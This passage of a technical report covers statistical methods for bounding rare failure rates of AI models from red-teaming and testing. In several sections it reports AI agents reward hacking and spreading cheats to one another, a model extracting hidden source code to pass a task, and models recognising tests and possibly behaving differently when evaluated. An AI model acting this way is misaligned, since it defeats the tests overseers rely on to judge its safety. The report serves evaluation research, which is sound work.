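deployment failure rate = Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ c × Σ Q(x)h(x) = c × test failure rate.

With c = 10, 300 clean trials give a 95% upper limit of 9.9% on the deployment failure rate. NPI's upper probability that the next use fails rises from 0.33% to 3.3%, and its upper probability of at least one failure in 100 uses rises from 25% to 77%. Once c reaches 101, the 95% limit exceeds 100%, so the clean trials no longer bound the deployment failure rate.

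If a team knows the ratio P(x)/Q(x) for each trial, it can get a better limit when some trials fail by scoring each pass as 0 and each failure as that input's ratio. The long-run average of these scores is the deployment failure rate, and with c = 10 they lie between 0 and 10, so Bayesian interval sampling applies. One failure in 300 trials then gives a limit of 10.0% if the failing input is ten times rarer in deployment than in testing, and 15.7% if it is ten times more common.

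Justifying c is hard because users type free text and few prompts recur. In practice, the ratio has to compare kinds of input, such as subjects or languages, and the team must assume that its prompts of each kind resemble the real ones. Under that assumption, a team that picks one of six categories at random for each trial, with equal probability, knows that no category can be more than six times as common in deployment as in testing, because no share can exceed 100%. Its limit is therefore 6.0% whatever the real mix. If up to 5% of real traffic falls outside all six categories, the limit rises by at most 5 percentage points.

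### How far benchmarks are from real queries

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and separately by sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

| Average similarity | By words | By meaning |
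|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with each other | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries, so running both does not approximate ordinary use much better than running one.

Some of this gap is expected, since harmful requests cover far fewer subjects than real queries do. We also can't get c from these figures, because they are averages over many prompts and c depends on the kind of input that the test covers worst. LMSYS-Chat-1M also samples ordinary use, and Kaur points out that an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary use but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

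### When a harsh test overstates the failure rate

Many red teams deliberately make attempts that differ from deployment prompts. If these attacks cause more failures than ordinary prompts do, testing should overstate the deployment failure rate, and an upper bound on the failure rate from testing would be safe to use for deployment.

This reasoning is strongest when the team makes the test harsher by changing one thing that can only add failures. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes hacking tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. If a safeguard only blocks answers, removing it can't make a single harmful answer less likely to reach the user. The argument is slightly weaker for an agent that works in many steps, because an agent that is blocked may look for a way around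 the safeguard.

The reasoning fails when a test is harsh in one respect and mild in another. An openly malicious prompt may be easier to refuse than a harmful request that looks innocent. In AISI's simulations of unauthorised attacks, the prompts asked only for a cybersecurity evaluation, so a red team that sent only jailbreaks would not have tested for this behaviour. AISI also turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, which made the test harsher. But language models simulated the whole environment, and if Astra noticed, it could have behaved better or worse as a result.

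Suppose that 1% of real requests are attacks and the system withstands 300 attacks in testing. If we assume that ordinary requests never cause failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 1% of 0.99%, or about one in 10,000. If the team instead tests 300 ordinary requests and sees no failures, those requests could still have a failure rate of almost 1%. The first figure is about a hundred times lower only because of the assumption that ordinary requests are safe.

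### Thirty families of ten paraphrases

Even if the test covers the right kinds of input, 300 prompts may provide much less evidence than 300 independent trials, because benchmark writers often produce many versions of a few templates. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 requests, each worded in ten ways, and the model passes them all. A prompt based on a new request is not exchangeable with these, because each of the 300 has nine paraphrases in the sample and the new prompt has none.

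The families themselves can be exchangeable. If each family counts as one trial, which fails when any of its ten prompts fails, NPI's upper probability that a new family fails is 1/31, or 3.2%, rather than 1/301. The 95% upper limit on the share of families that fail is 9.5%.

The 0.99% limit still holds for the average failure rate over these 30 requests if the paraphrases of each request are independent draws from its possible wordings. For any given average, 300 passes are most likely when all 30 requests have the same failure rate, and in that case the calculation is the same as for 300 independent trials. The limit does not apply to new requests.

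### The design effect

If paraphrases of the same request behave only somewhat alike, the 300 prompts are worth something between 30 and 300 independent trials. The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the family size and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. A ρ of 0 means that prompts in the same family are no more alike than prompts in different families, and a ρ of 1 means that they always give the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

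| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% limit after 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% |

Larger families of paraphrases shrink the effective sample size by a larger fraction. In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 with ρ = 0.1 reduce a benchmark's effective size to 29% of its nominal size. Writing more paraphrases soon stops helping, because at ρ = 0.1 thirty families of any size are worth at most 300 independent prompts.

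The design effect is an approximation for variances. Kaur therefore calls the table's method, which puts the effective sample size into a binomial formula, a heuristic and recommends modelling the correlation directly. A beta-binomial model of the families gives a limit of 1.4% at ρ = 0.1, so the heuristic is conservative here. It can fail badly when family sizes vary. If one template supplied 271 of the 300 prompts and 29 others supplied one each, the average family size would still be ten. The variance would be 25 times that of independent prompts, but the formula with m = 10 predicts only 1.9 times.

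A bigger difficulty is that teams estimate ρ from how failures cluster, so they can't estimate it when all 300 attempts pass. Without other evidence about ρ, the safe bound is 9.5%.

Failures in earlier tests could supply that evidence. According to Claude 2's model card, as cited by Kaur, one of the four flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled answers. At most about 1% of all answers in that test could have been harmful, so answers to the same prompt were probably far from independent.

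### Campaigns, crowds and teams of agents

Adaptive attacks make attempts even more dependent on each other, so Kaur counts an expert's 100 probes as one trial. If the expert started with a bad idea, all 100 may have pursued it. The whole campaign is the smallest unit a team can repeat under the same conditions, so a second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

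If none of five red-team campaigns of 100 messages each succeeds, the upper probability that the next campaign succeeds is 1/6, and the 95% upper limit on the share of campaigns that would succeed is 45%. Counting the messages as 500 separate trials would give a limit of 0.6% on the share of messages that would succeed.

One campaign can still be strong evidence if it usually succeeds against unsafe models and rarely against acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, a campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one, so finding nothing is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 passes and no failures to favour a failure rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000 by the same factor of nine.

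Public competitions can collect millions of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website run by a security company, reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models in a November 2026 contest, and that 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If the messages were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.01 percentage points. But only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 breaks each. A forecast for the next participant therefore rests on 4,508 trials at most, and a forecast for a new kind of harm rests on far fewer. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks in an earlier contest, but these covered just 44 harmful behaviours, so a forecast for a 45th rests on only 44 trials.

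AI agents that work together can also influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether reward hacking (cheating to pass an automated check) spreads between agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Finding no cheating among 300 agents working alone is therefore weak evidence that 300 agents working together won't cheat, and a connected network counts as one trial, however many agents it contains.

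A single agent with memory raises the same issue. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* says its model does not suit long conversations or agents that carry information from one task to the next. In those cases, the natural trial is everything that happens between two resets.

### Runs and scenarios in Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that each variant of a scenario runs five times. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. But GPT-6.2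 Sol scored 1.1%, so there were probably more runs.

The cheating rate over new scenarios can be bounded without knowing the number of runs, by treating each scenario as one trial and scoring it by the share of its runs in which the agent cheated. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 25 scores with an average of 0.8% give a 95% upper limit of about 12% on the average cheating rate over new scenarios of the same kind, however the cheating was spread among the 25. Nearly all of that 12% is due to the small number of scenarios, since 25 scenarios with no cheating would still give 11.3%. If each run were treated as a trial instead, one cheat in 125 runs would give a limit of 3.7%. More runs at the same rate would lower that limit, even though they would add no new scenarios.

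Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenario-level limit is 15% to 18%, depending on how concentrated the cheating was.

A developer should count runs when comparing two models on these 25 scenarios, but count scenarios when predicting behaviour in a 26th. If scenarios in the same environment give similar results, environments may be the right unit, and even no failures in all 11 would leave an upper limit of 24% on the failure rate. Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios, so applying any of these limits to real use requires a further assumption about how the scenarios relate to it.

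### Failures that the judge misses

If an automated judge catches only a share s of true failures, the rate of detected failures is s × p, where p is the true failure rate, so the team must divide its upper limit by s. If the judge catches half of failures, the upper limit after 300 clean trials doubles from 0.99% to 1.99%. False alarms matter less for a safety claim because they can only raise the upper limit, though they can also make the lower limit too high.

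The team has to estimate s by testing the judge on known failures. If the judge catches 10 out of 20, s is at least 27% with 97.5% confidence. After a clean test, the upper limit on the rate of flagged failures is 1.22%, also with 97.5% confidence. Dividing 1.22% by 27% gives an upper limit of 4.5% on the true failure rate, with at least 95% confidence overall. Even this limit assumes that the judge is as good at spotting unfamiliar failures as the 20 known ones.

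*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked several ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks against human review. A language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little. The judge's accuracy is less certain in ambiguous cases, which may be common among rare failures.

METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to complete software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Some scoring errors are discovered only after publication. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a loophole in the coding test SWE-bench that involved the projects' version history. Because the logs were public, others could assess how much the loophole had affected the results.

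Changing the judge can also change what counts as a failure. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also flags borderline answers, raises the failure rate and can make it high enough to measure with a modest test. An upper limit on this broader rate is still useful because it also limits the rate of serious failures, if the judge catches them. But a team can't pool results from two judges as if they came from the same kind of trial.

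### Models that recognise tests

The linking formula uses the same h(x) for testing and deployment, so it assumes that a given input is equally likely to cause a failure in both. That assumption may not hold if the model can detect that it is being tested.

Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. Newer models raise the same concern. OpenAI calls it "verbalized metagaming" when a model's written reasoning considers how the model will be graded or rewarded. It advises reading GPT-6 Astra's clean results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reported more signs of evaluation awareness.

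Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never fails on the ones it recognises. Its failure rate in testing is then a fifth of its rate on inputs it does not recognise as tests. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate on unrecognised inputs is 5.0%. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no upper bound on that rate.

A team could search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and exclude those trials, under a rule fixed in advance. If 240 of the 300 contain such a remark, the remaining 60 passes give a limit of 4.9%. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. If that happened in some of the 60, the true limit is higher, and the team has no direct way to count those cases.

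The trials also become dependent when the model recognises that it is being tested. Kaur considers a model that does so and adopts a single strategy for the whole evaluation. Its 300 answers then provide information about that strategy, and about the model's behaviour elsewhere only as far as the strategy reveals it. Adding more prompts doesn't remove this limit, and neither does combining several tests that the model handles in the same way.

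More realistic tests might bring the inputs closer to those in deployment and make the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI has tried to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Tests have to be realistic in every detail that the model could use to spot them, including the tools, the files and the consequences of its actions. A developer can check the forecast against failures after release, although a rare failure may take a very long time to appear there too.

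## How can testing be designed to narrow the bounds?

A distribution-free limit depends on where a team runs its trials as well as how many it runs. Tindemans and Strbac show how much this can matter when estimating the risk of blackouts in an electricity grid, the problem for which they developed the robust posterior.

### The blackout study

The simulation uses a random network with 1,000 nodes and 1,998 power lines. Each line fails independently with probability one in 10,000 in a given period. If several lines fail together, others can overload and trip. The simulation records the fraction of total demand that the network can no longer supply, and the aim is to bound the average of that fraction.

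Because the lines fail independently, the binomial distribution gives the exact probability of each number of simultaneous failures. There is a 98% probability that at most one line fails, and the network has enough spare capacity to prevent any loss in that case. Tindemans and Strbac ran 10,000 simulations in each of four groups, or strata: two, three, four and five failures. They ran none for six or more failures and allowed the loss there to be anything from 0 to 100%. For each simulated stratum, they computed a 99% interval for the average loss and multiplied it by the stratum's probability.

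| Lines that fail | Probability | Contribution to the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6 or more | 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 to 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Knowing nothing about what happens after six or more failures adds less than 1% to the upper limit, because that stratum is so improbable. If the researchers had drawn 40,000 simulations from the whole mix, about 39,300 would have had at most one failure and probably none would have had five. Even if no simulation had lost any power, an analysis that ignored the strata would have given an upper limit of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, twelve times higher than the stratified limit.

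The table also shows that more simulations would help most in the two-failure stratum, which supplies 93% of the upper limit. Its average loss could be as high as 6.1 × 10⁻⁴, but most of that figure reflects the number of simulations, since 10,000 simulations with no loss would still have left a limit of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴. Running 30,000 of the 40,000 simulations in this stratum, and 8,000, 1,700 and 300 in the other three, would reduce the contribution of sample size to the total limit from 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.8 × 10⁻⁶.

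Tindemans and Strbac give the total as a 99% interval. But adding the endpoints of four 99% intervals guarantees only 96% coverage, since any of the four could miss the true value. The actual coverage is probably higher, because slack in the other strata would usually offset a miss in one.

### Known weights in an AI evaluation

Developers can estimate from usage logs what share of sessions will be of each kind. Suppose the failure is an agent deleting a user's files without permission, and the agent has read-only access in 98% of sessions. If the operating system enforces that restriction, the failure rate in those sessions is zero. If a team runs 300 trials, all in sessions with write access, and sees no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate in such sessions is 0.99%. Since they make up 2% of all sessions, the upper limit for sessions overall is 2% of 0.99%, or about one in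 5,000.

If the 2% is an estimate from 200 of 10,000 logged sessions, the team can allow for error in it by combining two 97.5% limits, as it would for an imperfect judge. Multiplying the limit on the share of sessions (2.3%) by the limit on the failure rate within them (1.22%) gives an overall bound of 0.028%.

Without the enforced restriction, the team would also have to test the other 98% of sessions. If 150 trials there produced no failures, that stratum alone would add 1.9 percentage points to the upper bound on the overall failure rate.

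Simulated deployment could help estimate the weights, such as the share of sessions with write access. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that OpenAI's deployment simulation loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough. But the write-access share is much larger than any rare failure rate, so a simulation of modest size can estimate it well.

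### Drawing from a distribution in which failures are common

Importance sampling changes the distribution of the trials themselves and then corrects for the change. Take one fixed prompt. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. The team draws its answers from another distribution, q, called the proposal, which produces failures more often. Then

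failure rate = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

Each answer x has the weight p(x)/q(x), which corrects for sampling from q instead of p, just as the earlier ratio corrected for inputs that were rarer or more common in deployment than in testing. The estimated failure rate is the average weight over all sampled answers, counting each pass as 0. This estimate is right on average, as long as q can produce every failing answer.

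Suppose a prompt has two possible harmful answers.

| Harmful answer | Probability from the model | Probability from the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 0.0005 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.0001 |

The true failure rate is 0.011%. In 100 draws from the proposal, the team expects to get A 20 times and B 10 times. Weighting each A by 0.0005 and each B by 0.0001 gives (20 × 0.0005 + 10 × 0.0001)/100, or 0.011%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 answers for the same precision.

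Suppose there is also a third harmful answer, C, which the model gives once in 1,000 draws and the proposal gives once in a million. The true failure rate is now ten times as high as before, but 100 draws from the proposal will almost certainly miss C and give the same estimate of about 0.011%. If C turns up, its weight is 1,000 and the estimated failure rate is over 1,000%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error:

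variance of the estimate = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here μ is the true failure rate, N is the number of draws and r is the share of the proposal's answers that fail. χ² measures how unevenly the proposal boosts the failing answers, and it is 0 if they all become more likely by the same factor. The two terms in the brackets are 2.3 and 0.9 without C, but adding C raises the second to about 810,000, and a typical sample gives no sign of this. Yang and colleagues, whose method monitors its weights during training, also conclude that a team can't use the weights it has seen to certify that the proposal covers failures it has not seen.

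### Weights without a ceiling

The robust posterior requires a known range for the scores. In importance sampling the scores are weights, and the team rarely knows how large the weight of an unseen failure could be. Without a known maximum weight, there is no distribution-free upper limit on the average. A lower limit is still possible because weights can't be negative. In the example, 20 draws of A and 10 of B give a lower limit of about 0.007%, while 100 direct answers would nearly always give a lower limit of 0.

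The team can cap the weights by tossing a coin before each draw and sampling from the original model on heads and the proposal on tails. Every answer then keeps at least half its original probability, so no weight can exceed 2. But if 300 such draws produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.98%, twice the limit from direct sampling. Failures with tiny weights would not lower it. Mixing therefore makes the upper limit valid but can't make it lower than the limit from 300 answers drawn directly from the original model.

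Testers also have to mix the two distributions over whole answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* mixes them at every token (a word or part of a word). This keeps the weights finite, but an even mix allows a weight of up to 2 per token, so the upper limit on the weight of a 100-token answer is 2¹⁰⁰.

Importance sampling can lower the guaranteed limit only if the team knows that the proposal makes every possible failure more likely. The file-deletion test met this condition because it drew sessions with write access 50 times as often as they occur in real use, and deletions could happen only in those sessions. No failure could therefore have a weight above 1/50.

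### Results for single prompts

Most of the 2026 work on language models estimates how often one fixed prompt produces a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks* first sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, using five open models with one to 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but 74.0% of requests produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000. The corresponding shares for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

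Researchers drew 10,000 answers per request directly from each model, then 1,000 per request from a copy modified to fail more often, and reweighted the second set to estimate the original model's failure rate. The estimates generally agreed with the direct results, and in other tests the method needed up to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling. However, the comparison left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000, so it provides little evidence about rates far below one in 10,000, where the method would be most valuable.

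Yang and colleagues studied rarer events by choosing ones whose probabilities they could calculate accurately by other means. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular token in a short text generated by GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2, with probabilities down to one in a billion. They wanted estimates within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. By the rule of three, direct sampling needs about 3/μ samples to achieve this, where μ is the event's probability. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in texts of 50 tokens, direct sampling needed about 92 million samples, while the new method needed about 1,100 after training its proposal distribution. With training included, the saving was about 950-fold.

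The method did less well on events that could happen in more ways. When three given tokens had to appear in any order, it was less efficient than direct sampling for four of the five events tested. Real failures, such as an agent destroying data, can happen in many more ways than that, and there is no independent calculation to check their estimated rates against.

### When reweighting misses the failures that matter

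*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this weakness. It examines insecure code written by Qwen3-8B before and after training meant to make such code rarer. In one example, the model writes code that compares two secret tokens, and the time the comparison takes leaks information. Two thousand answers typically contain no failure, which supports an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show whether the training lowered it.

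ALE samples from a version of the model in which the failure is common. From one batch of 1,024 graded answers, it makes two estimates of the original model's failure rate. The main estimate measures how fast the logarithm of the failure rate is changing at the modified version and extends that trend in a straight line to the original. The other reweights the same failures. Of 41 straight-line estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, for rates as low as a few in 100,000.

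Reweighting was often more accurate when the sampled failures resembled the original model's failures, but it could be badly wrong when they didn't. On one programming task, where none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared in the sample, the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the true rate. Its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate, because resampling a batch can't reveal a kind of failure that the batch lacks. The straight-line estimate for the same task was 31% too high.

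However, the straight line is an assumption about shape, and its estimates were off by a factor of five on one task and eight on another. Which estimate to trust also depends on the overlap, which is unknown without the large direct count that the method is meant to avoid.

### Splitting promising answers

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model, rather than a proposal distribution, to generate many answers in parallel. The method pauses at intervals to shift effort towards the answers that look likely to fail. Suppose there are four partial answers, each with weight 1/4, and one looks likely to fail. The method makes two copies of it, each with weight 1/8. It then draws two of the other three to continue, each with weight 3/8, so the total weight remains 1. The estimated failure rate is the combined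 weight of the completed answers that failed.

The estimate is right on average however the method groups the partial answers, but poor grouping makes it vary widely between runs. One test estimated the probability, about 1.2 in 100,000, that TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, would produce a toxic story. Grouping partial stories by their current toxicity score was less efficient than direct sampling. The best version grouped them by the model's internal representations early on and by the score later, and was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Even then, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the probability being estimated, so a single run was not reliable.

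The guarantee is also much weaker than the estimate. Each of the 40 independent runs gives a number between 0 and 1, so Bayesian interval sampling can treat them as 40 trials, but the 95% upper limit is about 7%. The runs use about 570,000 answers in total. Sampling that many answers directly would produce around seven toxic stories and give a limit of 0.0023%.

One practical advantage of the method over a specialised proposal is that the developer can rescore the old answers if it later widens the definition of a failure. In one test of this, estimates from the best versions of the method were within about 2% of the new rate. Two proposal-based methods were about 60% off because their samples had concentrated on failures under the old definition.

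### Exact bounds from the model's own probabilities

A developer that can read the model's token probabilities can sometimes bound the failure rate of one prompt with no sampling error. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities. The total probability of the distinct harmful answers found so far is a lower bound on the failure rate, and 1 minus the total probability of the distinct answers judged harmless is an upper bound. Both bounds are certain if the judge has classified those answers correctly.

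Suppose an agent must reply to a prompt with a single command, and the commands the team has checked and found harmless have a combined probability of 99.9%. The failure rate is then at most 0.1%. The unchecked commands form a stratum of known weight, like the line failures in the blackout study. The team can sample from this stratum alone by subtracting the checked commands' probabilities at each token. If none of 300 draws is a failure, the 95% upper limit on the prompt's failure rate is 0.99% of 0.1%, or about one in 100,000. Direct sampling would need about 300,000 answers with no failures for the same limit.

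This works only for short replies, because a page of text has so many possible wordings that even thousands of checked replies would cover almost none of the total probability.

### From one prompt to many

A bound for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. *Estimating Tail Risks* had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request to Phi-4 about belittling someone because of their gender, the worst rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³, a factor of 300 million.

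Other methods estimate rates over a population of prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* estimates how often random inputs make a given token the model's top choice, for models with one to four layers and rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling often found no inputs that triggered the rarest events, so it estimated their rate as zero. A new method that searches the model's internal activations had less bias but depended on a fitted distribution for those activations. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when the scoring rule heavily penalized underestimates, which seems the more relevant comparison for a safety claim. The paper presents its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

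RARETRAP, a method from Eshra and colleagues, uses only prompts and answers, and breaks a rare event into steps. In a simplified version, a team sends 100 prompts, keeps the ten that produce the longest answers, and generates variations on them that produce answers at least as long. The team then repeats the selection and variation. If 30 of the next 100 answers exceed the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. The researchers applied the method to excessive length and repetition in ten open models, and to excessive length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs a score that rises gradually towards failure, so it would probably miss a fault that appears without warning.

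The prompts come from a formula that turns random numbers into strings of tokens, so the results don't describe real use. Eshra and colleagues call them "controlled reference measures, not […] estimates of deployment prevalence".

| Method | What varies between trials | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Tail Risks* | Answers to one prompt | Model weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Model weights |
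| Reichherzer and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Token probabilities from two versions of the model |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Ability to continue partial answers; internal representations for the best version |
| *Estimating Rare Events* | Random inputs | Internal activations |
| Eshra and colleagues | Generated prompts | Prompts and answers only |

A team that wants to bound the average failure rate over a population of prompts should usually test more prompts rather than sample more answers to each one. If it samples 100 answers to each of 300 prompts and all 30,000 pass, its upper limit is still 0.99%, because it has only 300 independent prompts. If it samples one answer to each of 30,000 prompts and all pass, the limit is 0.01%. Repeated answers are more useful when particular prompts matter in themselves, such as a jailbreak that is already circulating.

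## How should the bounds be reported and used in a release decision?

A developer can compare the lower and upper bounds on the failure rate with its tolerance, the highest rate it will accept. If the upper bound is within the tolerance, the developer can release the system. If the lower bound is above the tolerance, the developer should not release it. If the tolerance lies between the bounds, the trials are inconclusive, and the developer needs more trials or a different kind of evidence.

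### Two tolerances for the same 300 trials

After 300 trials without a failure, the NPI bounds on the probability that the next use fails are 0 and 0.33%, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. Both upper figures are below a tolerance of 1% per use. Both are above a tolerance of 0.01%, but the lower bound of 0 gives no reason to refuse release, so the developer is undecided. The table shows what other results from 300 trials would mean. Its rows marked "exact" use one-sided 95% limits.

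| Tolerance per use | Bounds | Release | Undecided | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | NPI, next use | 0 to 2 failures | 3 failures | 4 or more |
| 1% | Exact | 0 failures | 1 to 6 failures | 7 or more |
| 0.01% | NPI, next use | never | 0 failures | 1 or more |
| 0.01% | Exact | never | 0 failures | 1 or more |

The exact limits are a better guide to a release decision than NPI's upper probability for the next use. The same unknown failure rate will apply to every use after release, and NPI's upper probability is not an upper bound on that rate.

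At a tolerance of 0.01%, 300 trials can only lead to refusing release or reaching no decision. Release would require 9,999 trials without a failure under NPI's bound and 29,956 under the exact limit. A team that keeps testing because its first result was undecided should use a limit that accounts for the decision to continue, such as the betting limit.

Collecting a different kind of data can sometimes settle a release decision more efficiently than running more trials of the same kind. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied safety gates that refuse an agent's risky actions and let it try again. They declared in advance that they would approve a gate if its 95% limits were at most 25% for harm and at least 37% for task success. They couldn't decide on either of two gates from a log of 7,200 past episodes, because the log didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal.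 After rerunning only the episodes that each gate would have blocked, they approved one gate and declined the other. Live tests led to the same decisions.

### Where the tolerance comes from

Suppose each use of a system is worth £1 and each failure costs £10,000. If the failure rate is p, releasing the system gains £1 − p × £10,000 per use on average, which is positive if p is below 0.01%. This threshold is the tolerance, and it equals the benefit of a use divided by the cost of a failure.

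Walley's general rule in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996) is to prefer one action to another only if its expected advantage is positive under every probability in the set. For a choice between releasing a system and holding it back, this is the three-way rule above. But when neither action is preferable, Walley considers either one reasonable, so a developer could release a system whose upper bound is 33 times its tolerance and still be following the rule.

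*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several other rules that settle the undecided cases. Γ-maximin picks the action with the best worst case. After 300 clean trials, the worst case for release is an average loss of about £32 per use, so a developer following this rule would hold the system back. Γ-maximax picks the action with the best best case, so a developer following it would release the system. When failures would hurt people other than the developer, Γ-maximin seems the right default, because it requires the developer to show that the system is safe enough.

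A rule called E-admissibility keeps an action only if it is the best one under at least one probability in the set. It agrees with Walley's rule when there are two actions, but can differ when there are three. Suppose the developer could also release to a tenth of its users, with a tenth of the benefit and harm and a fixed overhead of 5p for each use that a full release would have had. This limited release beats holding back if the system never fails, and beats full release if the system fails 0.33% of the time, so Walley's rule keeps it. E-admissibility drops it because no failure rate makes it the best of the three. Dropping it would probably be a mistake, since the main reason for a limited release is to learn how often the system fails, and the calculation leaves out the value of that information.

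### Do wide bounds just produce indecision?

A common objection to lower and upper probabilities is that they leave people unable to decide. If a developer must decide by a release date and can tolerate a failure rate of at most 0.01%, a range of "between 0 and 0.33%" is little help.

A single probability of failure would give a release decision, but that decision would depend on the prior. After 300 passes, the chance that the next use fails is 0.17% under the Jeffreys prior, so the developer should not release the system. The chance falls to 0.0033% under a beta prior with a mean of 1% and the strength of one trial, and the developer should then release it.

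Walley replies that overly imprecise conclusions are the fault of the judgements behind them, not the method. One of Walley's examples can be adapted to red-teaming. Suppose a system refuses 99.9% of harmful requests written in code, and a new family of jailbreaks consists entirely of coded requests. The system's refusal rate on the new family could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the family could make up less than 0.1% of coded requests. If the team can also judge that the family makes up at least 1% of coded requests, the system must refuse at least 90% of it. The first bounds were correct, and they were wide because this judgement was missing.

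Coolen would rather show every decision that the evidence makes reasonable than a single "optimal" one that depends on hidden assumptions. Coolen also recommends running several methods side by side and examining the assumptions of any that disagree sharply with NPI. In the earlier example of 1,000 measured prompts, the average failure rate was six in a million with the straight-line tail, while the robust posterior's upper limit was 0.37%. At a tolerance of 0.01%, only the first figure supports release. Seeing both figures shows a developer that its decision depends on the shape of the tail.

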